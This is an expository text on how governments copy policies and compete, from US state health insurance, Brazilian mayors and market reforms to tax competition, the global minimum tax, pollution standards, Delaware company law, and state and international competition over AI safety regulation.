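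### Following states and pairs of states

Most statistical research on diffusion uses event-history analysis, which is related to the survival analysis that Scheffer and colleagues applied to ageing states. Here the event being studied is when a state adopts a policy, rather than when a state ends. Each state is counted once for every year it goes without the policy, and drops out of the data once it adopts. Researchers estimate how a state's chance of adopting in a given year depends on factors such as its income, its politics and how many of its neighbours already have the policy.

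This method cannot easily include the results those neighbours got. The political scientist Craig Volden addressed this by studying pairs of states, an approach already used in research on war to study which countries attack which. *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008) explains the approach. Each observation pairs a state that might copy with a state it might copy from, in a particular year, so 50 states give 2,450 pairs a year. The outcome is one if the first state moved towards a policy the second already had, and zero otherwise. Researchers can then test whether such moves are more common when the second state's policy was working, or when the same party governed both states.

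Gilardi and Füglister use an invented example to show a limit of studying imitation by comparing pairs of governments. Zurich changes to a policy that Geneva and Bern already have. The method records two possible imitations, although Zurich made one decision and may not have looked at either canton. The method can reveal patterns across thousands of pairs, but it can't show that any particular government copied another.

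Comparing states in pairs can also produce patterns that aren't there, as Frederick Boehmke pointed out in 2008. Suppose that ten rich states pass a law first and 30 others follow, each for its own reasons. The first followers can only become more like the ten rich states, because nobody else has the law yet. A careless analyst would conclude that states prefer to copy rich ones. Boehmke recommends leaving out pairs that already have the same policy, since neither state has anything to copy from the other.

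### Health insurance for children

*States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) applied the method to the Children's Health Insurance Program. Congress created the program in 1997 to help states insure children whose families earned too much for Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people, but too little to buy private insurance. States could decide many details, such as the income limit, the benefits, the waiting period and whether families paid part of each bill.

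Volden tracked the changes states made to their programs between 1998 and 2001, and classed states as successful or not after adjusting for their circumstances. States were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. They also copied states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors. Boehmke's problem is less serious here than usual because states were changing several parts of their programs in different directions rather than all moving towards one law.

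Volden's study is some of the best evidence that states learn, because it covers the results of the policies as well as their dates. Other states' success had a stronger effect on changes that cut costs than on changes that raised them, and a stronger effect when legislatures made the change than when agencies did. These results are consistent with legislators wanting proof before they cut a program for children, but also with legislators deciding to cut first and then looking for a successful state to point to.

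Children's insurance was also an unusually easy subject to learn about. The states started at about the same time, used federal money, and had roughly the same goal. Gilardi and Füglister had difficulty measuring success in the health insurance subsidies of the 26 Swiss cantons. They counted a canton as successful if it paid each recipient more than they predicted from its insurance premiums, number of recipients and use of federal funds. On this measure, Vaud did well in 2000 and Geneva did badly. But as they concede, not every canton wants to be generous, and one trying to save money might have preferred to copy Geneva.

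### The growing importance of party

DellaVigna and Kim studied many more policies, using 602 laws that American states adopted between the 1950s and 2020 on subjects from guns to education. They tested which other states' earlier decisions best predicted a state's own. For each state, they identified the nearest third of the other states, the third most similar in population and economy, and the third most similar in presidential voting. They also grouped states by which party, if either, controlled the governorship and both houses of the legislature.

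They then measured whether a law was unusually common among similar states. Suppose 16 states have adopted it. If five of them are among the 15 nearest to Ohio, about as many as expected by chance, the measure is close to zero. If ten are, it is close to one. The table uses some of their estimates to show how likely a state is to adopt a law in a given year when this measure is one, if the likelihood would otherwise be 5%.

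| States where the law is unusually common | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby states | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| States that vote similarly for president | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| States under the full control of the same party | No consistent effect | 9.1% |

Geography was the best predictor of which states would adopt a policy until about 2000. It has stayed about as useful since, but party control now predicts adoption better. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of an imaginary law from California. The law spread mainly through the West under the patterns of the 1990s, but under those of the 2010s it went to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and became less likely to reach Utah and Arizona.

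State decisions about Medicaid became more partisan. When states could first join the program in 1966, 26 did so within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined. The Affordable Care Act later offered states money to extend Medicaid to more adults, with the federal government paying the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and at least 90% after that. Most Democratic states accepted, but many Republican states refused, even though a larger share of people in Republican states than in Democratic ones stood to benefit. If states had been matching the policy to local need, Republican states should have been more likely to accept.

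Voters in Republican and Democratic states might simply want different things. To check, DellaVigna and Kim used opinion surveys to measure how similar voters' views were in 33 states, and used migration between states as a rough measure of information flow and competition. Allowing for these reduced the importance of geography by more than a third but barely changed the importance of party control. Between 1990 and 2020, when one party gained full control of a state, the state's yearly chance of adopting a law that leaned toward that party rose by about 2 percentage points relative to its chance of adopting one that leaned toward the other party. Its chance of adopting a neutral law did not rise. Between 1950 and 1989, gaining full control made no such difference. These results from changes in party control are better evidence of cause and effect than the adoption patterns, which DellaVigna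 and Kim present as descriptive.

New laws also spread faster than they used to, but often not very far. More laws now reach 11 to 20 states within ten years, while the share that reaches more than 20 has not grown. When a law spreads quickly through one party's states and then stops, the other party may have rejected a bad law or refused to consider a good one.

The data can't show whether states copied the laws that worked, because DellaVigna and Kim did not know how well most of the laws worked. They could separate the effective from the ineffective for most of the 53 policies they took from economists' studies, and party had become more important to the spread of both kinds. That is a reason to worry that states don't copy what works, but many states had to decide before the economists published anything. Copying within a party also doesn't rule out learning, since Republican officials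 may pay close attention to results in Texas and ignore those in California. Migration between states is a poor measure of that kind of attention, because legislators can hear about another state's law at a party conference even if nobody moves between the two states.

### What officials want to know

Experiments can directly test whether officials are interested in evidence. In a study published in 2017, Daniel Butler, Volden and colleagues described other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies to American municipal officials and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials ideologically inclined against a policy were less willing to learn about it. This bias weakened when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that officials of their own party elsewhere had adopted it. So partisanship can keep officials from learning about a policy, though they may still take notice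 of a clear success. But asking for more information in a survey is much easier than changing a city's policy.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured what municipal governments in Brazil did. The country's 5,570 municipalities have directly elected mayors with considerable power over local policy. The paper's two experiments together covered 2,150 municipalities.

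In the first experiment by Hjort and colleagues, 764 officials, most of them mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the results of a study of early childhood programs. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. Most then moved their beliefs toward the results, though about a quarter did not change theirs. The researchers found no sign that officials accepted only the results they wanted to hear.

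The officials were worse at judging how much weight a study deserved. A nationwide American study had nearly 38 times as many participants as one in Michigan, but relative to their earlier beliefs, officials gave it only about five times as much weight. They also paid no more attention to studies from Colombia and Jamaica, which are closer to Brazil in income, than to American ones. Governments that learn from small or distant trials in this way may copy a policy whose good result was due to chance.

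The second experiment took place at a convention for mayors who were about to start new terms. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and left another 937 uninvited for comparison. The presenter described several rigorous trials of the letters, including one in Peru where a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%. Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the comparison group used reminders, and attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

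Fewer than two in five of the invited mayors attended, so the invitations raised adoption by only about 4 percentage points among all those invited. For those who attended, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 21 points. Some mayors may have acted because the session reminded them that such letters exist, not because the research persuaded them. But tax officials who had not been at the convention also ended up with more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that attendees shared the evidence with their colleagues.

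The letters were cheap, easy to send and unlikely to upset either party, so mayors might be much slower to act on evidence about closing a hospital. Yet two-thirds of municipalities were not using even this simple policy, although the other third were. A 45-minute talk should have made little difference if governments were good at finding out what worked in neighbouring municipalities. The knowledge also came from randomized trials that researchers had written up and a presenter had summarized, and having thousands of separate governments had not been enough to spread it.

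### Countries and market reforms

A mayor can wait for the results of a randomized trial before sending taxpayers a new letter, but nobody can run such a trial of a whole economic system. *Learning the Wealth of Nations* (Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri, 2010) examines whether countries learned from each other's growth instead. It classifies 133 countries as either market-oriented or interventionist in each year between 1950 and 2001.

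In one model, each government starts with beliefs about how fast its economy would grow with and without market-oriented policies. Every year it revises these beliefs using growth at home and abroad, giving more weight to nearby countries. It chooses market-oriented policies if it expects the gain in growth to outweigh the political drawbacks, which are smaller for richer and more democratic countries and larger during a civil war.

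The model can explain why countries turned to markets so late. Most governments had reason to distrust markets after the Depression, and in the 1950s interventionist economies grew faster than market-oriented ones. The evidence changed only when growth collapsed in the late 1970s and 1980s, especially in interventionist countries. So governments could have learned sensibly from one another for decades and still kept policies they would later abandon.

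Buera and colleagues report that the model correctly predicts 77% of countries' policy changes to within three years, compared with only 25% if it assumes that governments never update their beliefs. It also predicts almost 97% of countries' policies correctly, but this is a weaker test. Countries changed policy in only about 2% of cases, so guessing that each would keep last year's policy would be right about 98% of the time.

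Much of that gap disappears if the model also allows for worldwide trends, whatever their cause. It then predicts 87% of changes with learning and 70% without. Buera and colleagues object that learning may have caused the trend. To support this, they fitted the model to data up to 1990 and used it to forecast the next 11 years. The version with learning predicted about three-quarters of the further rise in the number of market-oriented countries, while a version with a worldwide trend but no learning predicted less than a quarter.

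The forecast is good evidence for some learning, but the model leaves out international lenders. Many countries whose growth collapsed in the 1980s also ran out of money and borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, which often required market reforms in return. Governments that switched because they needed a loan would have done so at about the same time as those that had changed their minds. Buera and colleagues also inferred what governments believed from what they did, and the surveys used to check those inferences cover few countries and fit them only loosely on most questions.

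In Buera and colleagues' model, the typical government in 2001 thought that markets raised growth by about half a percentage point a year, but was too unsure to rule out that they lowered it, even after half a century of results from more than a hundred countries. They estimate that another shock as large as the Great Depression would push 5% to 10% of market-oriented countries back to intervention.

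### State laws on artificial intelligence

American states are copying one another's laws on artificial intelligence before there are any results to learn from. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. New York's law has the same two main requirements but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

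New York copied California's law before it took effect on January 1, 2026, when nobody had yet tried the policy. Hochul presented the similarity as an advantage because it gave two leading technology states a common standard. That is a reasonable motive, since companies find it easier to follow one set of rules than two. But the two states will learn less from each other than if they had tried different approaches.

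States might not learn much about safety by comparing their laws on AI developers, because developers generally sell the same models in every state. If California's law makes a model safer, the model becomes safer in Ohio too, so comparing the two states will show no difference. States can still find out whether companies comply and whether incident reports are useful. Comparisons would be more informative for laws about how people use AI, such as in schools or in hiring, because one state's schools can follow different rules from another's.

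Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to stop states' experiments with AI laws through pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 after weeks of intense debate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Supporters then hoped to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. By December, the House majority leader said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

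President Trump had called for a single federal standard for AI in place of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In December 2025 he issued an executive order. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* says that the order directed agencies to challenge state laws, and that the administration also pressed Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. This is coercion too, but it aims to stop a policy from spreading. In March 2026 the White House published a framework urging Congress to act. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) points out that the framework did not itself change the law.

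Members of Congress then began to offer national rules in exchange for pre-empting state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

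By early December the main proposals had moved away from pre-emption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, including Trahan's revised bill. Each would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law.

The ban in the June draft would have covered the laws whose effects are hardest to compare between states, so it would have prevented less learning than a ban on all state AI laws. But it would still have stopped states from finding out whether their reporting rules were workable, during three years in which the technology was likely to change a great deal.

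Policies that begin in U.S. states often become national, but not after any predictable number of states have adopted them. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, collected 170 such policies, 81 of which became national through legislation, court rulings or executive orders. Some did so after a handful of states had adopted them and others after more than 40, with little clustering in between. The type of policy and the wealth, politics and population of the first states to adopt it barely helped predict whether it would become national. This gives little reason to think that national governments wait for state trials to produce clear results.

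### How much of it is learning

Nobody has measured what share of policy diffusion comes from learning. Learning has probably accounted for a minority of the copying between American states since 2000, because party control predicts adoption better than anything else DellaVigna and Kim measured, even after they allowed for voters' opinions. Earlier copying between neighbours may have involved more learning, but competition and shared problems would have produced a similar pattern. Learning seems to be strongest when governments agree on a goal, can measure progress towards it, and find the policy cheap or politically easy to adopt. Children's insurance and tax letters met most of these conditions.

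Almost all of this research is about how governments adopt policies, but correcting mistakes also requires governments to drop policies. Repeals are rare, so the main source of DellaVigna and Kim's data does not record them. Governments may be amending bad laws instead of repealing them, or they may be leaving them in place. Alcohol prohibition is one of the best-known cases of American governments trying a policy and changing their minds. Connor and Clauset left it out of their data because states had reversed their laws while it was still spreading, which did not fit the pattern of the other policies.

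## Races to the bottom in taxes, subsidies and standards

Governments also copy one another for fear of losing business. If Kentucky cuts its tax on factories, Tennessee may cut its own to keep the factories it has, even if the tax was a good one. A race to the bottom occurs when governments competing for mobile firms, money or people cut taxes or standards below the level they would jointly choose. A low tax does not by itself show that a race has happened, since residents may want low taxes.

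### Why competing towns tax too little

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986) gave what became a standard account of the mechanism in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*. They imagine a country of many identical towns. The country has a fixed amount of capital, such as machinery, and owners move it to wherever it earns most after tax. Land can't move, and there are no spillovers between towns. Each town is too small to affect the national return on capital and assumes the others won't change their taxes.

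Suppose one town contains $1 billion of capital and taxes it at 2%, which raises $20 million a year. The town considers increasing the tax by 1%, from 2% to 2.02%. If no capital moved, this would raise another $200,000 a year. But if 0.2% of the capital, or $2 million, left, the town would lose about $40,000 of tax on it and gain only about $160,000 overall.

Residents lose the full $200,000. Owners of capital won't accept less than the return they can earn elsewhere, so the tax comes out of what residents earn from their land. Residents get $160,000 of services in return, so they pay $1.25 for each dollar of services. In general, if a 1% increase in the tax drives out *e*% of the capital, a dollar of services costs residents 1/(1 − *e*) dollars.

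The extra 25 cents is not a cost to the country as a whole, because another town now taxes the capital that left. If every town raised its tax by 1% at once, capital would have no reason to move, and each town would collect the full $200,000. In the model, all the towns end up with the same tax and none loses capital, but the fear of losing it is enough to keep services below the level residents would choose together.

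The harm may be small. Suppose residents value the first dollar of services per person at $2 and each further dollar at one cent less than the one before. They would do best with $100 of services each, because they value every dollar after that at less than $1. Towns that face a cost of $1.25 per dollar of services stop at $75, and the net benefit falls from $50 per person to about $47. If a 1% tax increase drove out a third of a percent of the capital instead, towns would stop at $50 and the net benefit would fall to $37.50.

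A fixed charge per resident would avoid the problem because it doesn't drive capital away. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that a town that could set such a charge would not tax capital at all. But poor households would pay as much as rich ones, and few governments rely on such a charge.

Federalism can also make taxes too high. If a national government and a state both tax petrol, when one raises its tax, it reduces the sales that the other can tax. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a government that ignores the other's loss will overtax.

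### Competition as a restraint on waste

The towns in this example spend all their revenue on things that residents want. But in *The Power to Tax*, Brennan and Buchanan assume a government, which they call Leviathan, that tries to collect as much as it can beyond the cost of its services. If people and capital can move at no cost, and nobody prefers one place to another, no Leviathan can tax more than its services cost, because everyone would leave. Competition then limits taxes as a constitutional rule would.

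Suppose provinces had to pay for a service that benefits everyone in the country, wherever they live. In the extreme case, no province would provide it, because residents could avoid the tax by moving to a neighboring province and still enjoy the benefit. Brennan and Buchanan argue that even then, people might be better off without the service than with a central government that provides it and overcharges them.

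The table extends the example of the towns to show residents' net benefit per person when governments waste nothing and when they waste a fifth of what they collect.

| Tax per person | Net benefit, no waste | Net benefit, a fifth wasted |
|---|---|---|
| $75 | $46.88 | $27.00 |
| $100 | $50.00 | $28.00 |
| $125 | $46.88 | $25.00 |
| $160 | $32.00 | $14.08 |

Suppose competition holds the tax at $75. If governments waste nothing, residents are better off than under a government without rivals that charges more than $125. But if governments waste a fifth of their revenue at every level of tax, cutting the tax from $100 to $75 leaves residents slightly worse off, because useful services shrink along with the waste. The gain is large only if competition makes governments cut waste before services, since eliminating the waste would be worth almost $19 to each resident. Officials might instead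 cut useful services, such as a library, and keep wasteful spending, such as their official cars.

A race to the bottom in taxes is harmful if residents would gain from all the competing governments raising the tax together, given how those governments would actually spend the money. If they would waste most of it, competition is a useful restraint on them. Economists who agree about how capital moves can therefore still disagree about tax competition, because they disagree about how well governments spend.

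Swiss municipalities provide some evidence for Brennan and Buchanan. Agrawal and colleagues describe research by Marius Brülhart and Mario Jametti, who found that where elected officials had more control over taxes, municipalities with more competitors tended to have lower taxes, while among those that set taxes by direct vote, the ones with more competitors tended to have higher taxes. We would expect this if competition restrains officials most where voters restrain them least, although lower taxes don't prove that there was less waste.

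Brennan and Buchanan concede that moving is costly, and that a province with sunny beaches or oil can overcharge people who want to be there. They also predict that provinces will try to escape competition by having the central government collect a uniform tax and share out the money. They regard this as a cartel in which the central government punishes any province that undercuts the rest.

### Profits that move on paper

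Races to the bottom are most clearly harmful when governments compete for companies' reported profits rather than their factories. A multinational can give its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. The profit then appears in the low-tax country, although the work happens elsewhere.

A small country can gain a lot by cutting its corporate tax rate. Suppose companies there earn $1 billion a year, which the government taxes at 25%. It cuts the rate to 5%, and foreign companies respond by reporting another $20 billion of profit there. Its revenue rises from $250 million to $1.05 billion. If other countries had been taxing the $20 billion at 25%, they lose $5 billion while this one gains $800 million. The companies keep the remaining $4.2 billion.

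*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimated how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens by comparing foreign and local firms within each haven. Local firms typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit before tax for every dollar they pay in wages. Foreign firms in Ireland reported $8 per dollar of wages. In high-tax countries, foreign firms were slightly less profitable than local ones. Differences in how much machinery and other capital the firms used could explain at most a tenth of foreign firms' higher profitability in the havens.

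"The Missing Profits of Nations" concludes that in 2015 multinational companies moved to tax havens 36% of the profits they made outside their parent company's country. For American companies the share was more than half. Returning these profits to the countries where they were earned would raise domestic profits by about 20% in high-tax European Union countries and 5% in developing countries, and cut them by 55% in the havens. A second method, based on havens' unusually large exports of services and receipts of interest, gave similar totals, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk in the wage data.

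The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that the study confuses tax competition with evasion, as if rich New Yorkers who move to Florida were hiding their income in the Cayman Islands. Much profit shifting is legal. But a New Yorker who moves to Florida has to live under its government, and may have compared the two states' schools and courts as well as their taxes. A company's decision to move profits on paper doesn't show which country is better governed.

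Tørsløv and colleagues report that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, and cite competition as one reason. Rich countries' corporate tax revenue did not fall in the same way as a share of national income, partly because governments taxed more kinds of profit and profits grew.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed in principle to a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals with annual revenues above €750 million. If a company pays only 5% in a low-tax country, that country can collect the missing 10 percentage points itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. A country that keeps its tax below 15% then saves the company nothing and loses the uncollected tax to another government.

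More than 65 countries had begun to carry out the agreement by January 2026 (CommBank, *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries*, 2026). That month its members weakened it by exempting companies with American parents from the two rules under which other countries collect the missing tax, on the ground that American law already taxes those companies' profits enough (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). The exemption covers the companies that Tørsløv and colleagues found shifting the largest share of their profits.

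Low-tax countries can still charge American companies 15% on the profits they report there. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* calls these domestic taxes a "primary mechanism" of the system. Ireland, which attracted foreign profits with a low tax rate, is already gaining revenue from the agreement to limit such rates. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) reports that the new tax and strong earnings in the technology sector helped Ireland collect a record €10.8 billion in corporate tax in November 2026. The finance minister expects the new tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

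Other countries may gain less. In *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting*, Boukal, Janský and Palanský used tax returns and company accounts to project that Slovakia's corporate tax revenue would rise by 4%. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, still puts worldwide losses from cross-border tax abuse at $583 billion a year in *The State of Tax Justice 2026*, including tax lost on wealth that individuals hide abroad. Countries plan to settle the text of a United Nations tax convention in mid-2027.

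Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, find that low-tax countries now compete through incentives tied to real business activity and through special regimes designed to fit the global minimum tax. They expect the tax to reshape competition rather than end it. Incentives tied to real activity at least make countries compete for that activity rather than for profits booked on paper, but this is the kind of race that Zodrow and Mieszkowski described.

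### Bids for factories and data centres

American states have long competed for business through deals with individual firms as well as through general tax rates. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar reported in 2020 that tax breaks and subsidies for business equalled nearly 40% of a typical state's corporate tax revenue in 2014. The average deal with a single firm was worth $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $119,000 a job. Poorer places offered more per job, but firms tended to choose richer and more urban places.

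Slattery and Zidar compared places that won firms with subsidies to the runners-up for the same firms. The comparison is sensible because each firm had considered both places suitable. Employment in the firm's industry rose by roughly 1,500 in the winning place, about as many jobs as the average deal promised. Slattery and Zidar did not find strong evidence that the deals increased growth in the wider local economy.

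Bidding can send a factory to the place that values it most. If a plant is worth $100 million to one county and $60 million to another, the first will win the auction. But that county has to pay about $60 million for a plant that one of the two would have got anyway, and other taxpayers have to make up the money. The counties would do better to agree not to bid, unless the firm would otherwise choose the county that values the plant less.

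More recently, states have competed for data centres. These cost billions of dollars to build and equip but need few permanent staff, so a tax break on their equipment can cost a great deal per job. Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, reported in April 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year this way. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That counts as success for Virginia, but companies would have built most of those data centres in other states, so the country as a whole gained much less.

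### Pollution standards

Many supporters of federal pollution rules believe that states would otherwise attract firms by letting them pollute. Each state would gain by relaxing its standards whatever the others did, but all would be worse off if they all did so. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) asks why competition between states should be harmful when competition between makers of ordinary goods is not. A state in effect sells firms the right to operate there in exchange for taxes and compliance with its rules.

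Revesz relies on a model by Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab in which states compete for capital that raises wages but also pollutes. Suppose allowing another ton of emissions would attract enough capital to raise local wages by $50,000. The state will allow it only if the harm to residents is less than $50,000. That is also the right decision for the country, because the wages measure the output that the country would otherwise lose. States in the model therefore don't race to the bottom, because the people who gain from laxer rules also breathe the polluted air.

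This depends on states taxing capital exactly enough to cover the services it uses, such as fire protection. If the new capital brought in $20,000 of tax beyond that, the state would accept up to $70,000 of harm, and its standards would be too lax. If a tax break instead left the state $20,000 short, it would accept only $30,000, and its standards would be too strict. Revesz concludes that competition can push standards in either direction, so it doesn't justify federal minimum standards in general. Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model is a reason to expect lax standards, because governments that can't use fixed charges have to tax capital. The subsidies that states offer to large plants are a reason to expect strict ones.

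Revesz also argues that a federal pollution rule would only shift the race to other policies. A state that can no longer attract firms with lax pollution rules may weaken its protection of workers instead, and if federal law prevents that too, it may cut taxes. He calls race-to-the-bottom arguments "frontal attacks on federalism" because ending the race would require taking away all the states' powers. The response of low-tax countries to the minimum tax suggests that he is right about this displacement. But a federal rule can still be worthwhile if it leads governments to compete in less damaging ways, such as by offering tax breaks instead of letting firms poison rivers.

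A race to the bottom in environmental standards seemed more plausible around 1970, when people widely thought that states had failed badly on the environment, as Swire recalls in a defence of federal rules. But in 2001 Matthew Potoski used a survey of state air-pollution agencies to show that some states had gone beyond federal clean-air standards, which we would not expect in a race to the bottom.

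David Konisky looked for a race to the bottom in enforcement, where a state can be lenient without changing its laws. He studied how strictly states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste rules between 1985 and 2000, and reported in 2007 that states did respond to the states they competed with for investment, but followed stricter competitors as well as laxer ones. This is good evidence against a simple race, but it doesn't show what states would have done without federal minimum standards and federal officials who could step in if enforcement became too weak.

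Brazilian counties could have passed river pollution on to their neighbours even if no firm had been able to move, so the pollution near county borders is not evidence of a race to the bottom either.

### Strict rules that spread

Sometimes competition makes rules stricter. California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did, and federal law lets it set tougher standards than the national ones if it gets a waiver. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards, and more than a dozen have. The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the "California effect" in 1995.

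California's strict car emissions standards can spread to other places because they apply to cars sold in the state, wherever they are made. A factory can escape a state's smoke limits by moving to Nevada, but a carmaker in Nevada still has to meet California's standards to sell cars to Californians. Few carmakers will give up such a large market. Once they have designed a cleaner car, they can sell it elsewhere at little extra cost, and they may want other governments to require it so that their competitors have to catch up. Vogel found that German carmakers, which already sold cars in California, supported stricter standards in Europe.

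The effect depends on a large market and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several. A small state with tough rules may only lose sales. California also needs waivers from the federal government. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling the latest ones, and California and other states sued.

### Company law in Delaware

An American company can incorporate in any state, even one where it does no business, and that state's law then governs the relations between its managers and shareholders. About two-thirds of the 500 largest companies have chosen Delaware, which earns a large share of its revenue from their fees. William Cary, a former chairman of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware had won this business by favouring managers, who choose where to incorporate, over shareholders.

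Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law. Its managers would find it harder to raise money, and a rival could buy the company cheaply and dismiss them. Roberta Romano tested this in 1985 and found that share prices tended to rise when companies reincorporated in Delaware. Investors evidently didn't expect the change to harm them. But many companies reincorporated because they were planning mergers, and news of those plans may also have raised prices.

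Robert Daines reported in 2001 that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that this difference existed only among smaller companies in the years he studied and disappeared after 1996. Together, these findings are good evidence against Cary's claim that Delaware law harms shareholders, but weak evidence that it makes them richer. None of these studies measured effects on workers or customers.

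Delaware now faces more competition for incorporations. After Tesla and several other companies moved their incorporation to Texas or Nevada, Delaware changed its law in 2025 to make it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a company's controlling owner. Winter's argument is weaker for companies with a controlling owner, because a rival can't take over the company if the owner refuses to sell.

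### Competition between countries over AI

Countries that want to lead in artificial intelligence may avoid safety rules that would slow their own developers. As in an arms race, each may fear falling behind more than the risks of moving too fast. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by taking fewer precautions, but a careless winner may cause a disaster for everyone. In their model, adding teams generally makes disaster more likely. Letting teams know how close their rivals are can also make it more likely, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has more reason to skip precautions.

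This differs from a tax race because the danger crosses borders. A country that delays a powerful system for six months to test it bears all the losses from falling behind, but other countries share the benefit of avoiding an accident. Each country therefore has two reasons to be too lax, and Revesz's defence of competition doesn't apply, since it assumes that the people who gain from lax rules also suffer the harm.

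Some governments have cited competition when loosening their rules on AI. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. His administration's AI plan that July was called *Winning the Race*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the European Union's rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months, as part of an effort to make European firms more competitive.

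These events are consistent with a race to the bottom, but they are weak evidence that foreign competition caused the changes. Technology companies had domestic reasons to lobby for looser rules, and politicians who dislike regulation can use China as an argument against it. China itself has required providers of public chatbots to pass security reviews since 2023, although much of that effort goes into censorship. The American bills of late 2026 that would let a regulator block dangerous models show that a country in a race can still consider stricter rules. In theory, competition clearly gives governments an incentive to neglect safety, but nobody has shown how strongly they respond to it.

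If a country regulates which AI systems companies may sell there, a developer can't escape the rule by moving abroad, so the rule may spread, as California's car standards did. Rules on how companies may develop AI are easier to escape, so governments have more reason to fear that these rules will drive developers away.

### Which races a single authority would end

Capital can leave a town or a country, but for now it can't leave the world. An authority that set business taxes everywhere, without delegating those decisions, would therefore end tax competition and profit shifting between countries. It could also end the rivalry between countries over AI by controlling who develops it, and it wouldn't need to be wise or benevolent to do either.

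Under a world government, bidding for factories would be more likely to return. American states still bid against each other even though they share a national government. Regional officials would do the same if the world government let them offer subsidies and judged them by jobs or growth. They might also be lenient with polluters, as Chinese township officials seem to have been near township borders, even under a powerful central government. An AI controller might avoid this if AI systems that shared its goals ran the regions, but not if they had to compete for its approval.

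Tax havens can also reappear within countries. Gaul and Schulz (2026), in *The effect of global anti-tax avoidance efforts on sub-national profit shifting*, traced which multinationals owned subsidiaries in places with low local taxes. When international rules tightened, the firms most affected expanded in these places, where revenue from profit taxes rose strongly. A single authority could prevent this by setting every local tax, but would lose the advantages of fitting taxes and services to local preferences.

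Ending tax competition would also remove a check on waste, and ending competition between states over company law would leave shareholders no other state's law to choose. Brennan and Buchanan want constitutional limits on a central government's taxes because citizens can't escape those taxes by moving within the country. Such limits would do little to restrain a single AI controller that nobody could force to obey them. In the example of the towns, an authority that ended the race and spent the money well would raise each resident's net benefit by about $3. If it charged $160 instead of $100, each resident would be about $15 worse off than during the race.

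## Why separate countries adopt the same institutions

Competition for mobile firms pushes countries towards similar tax rates, but countries also resemble one another in areas where they aren't competing for firms. Nearly all of them have a central bank and compulsory schooling, and more than 170 have a value-added tax, which France introduced in 1954. If most of the United Nations' 193 member states copied their institutions from the same few places, they amount to far fewer than 193 independent experiments in government.

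### Fifty countries and five approaches

Suppose 50 countries want to stop former prisoners from reoffending, and each independent approach has a 5% chance of success. If every country tries a different approach, the chance that they all fail is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. If all 50 governments run programmes but copying leaves only five distinct approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%.

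| Distinct approaches | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
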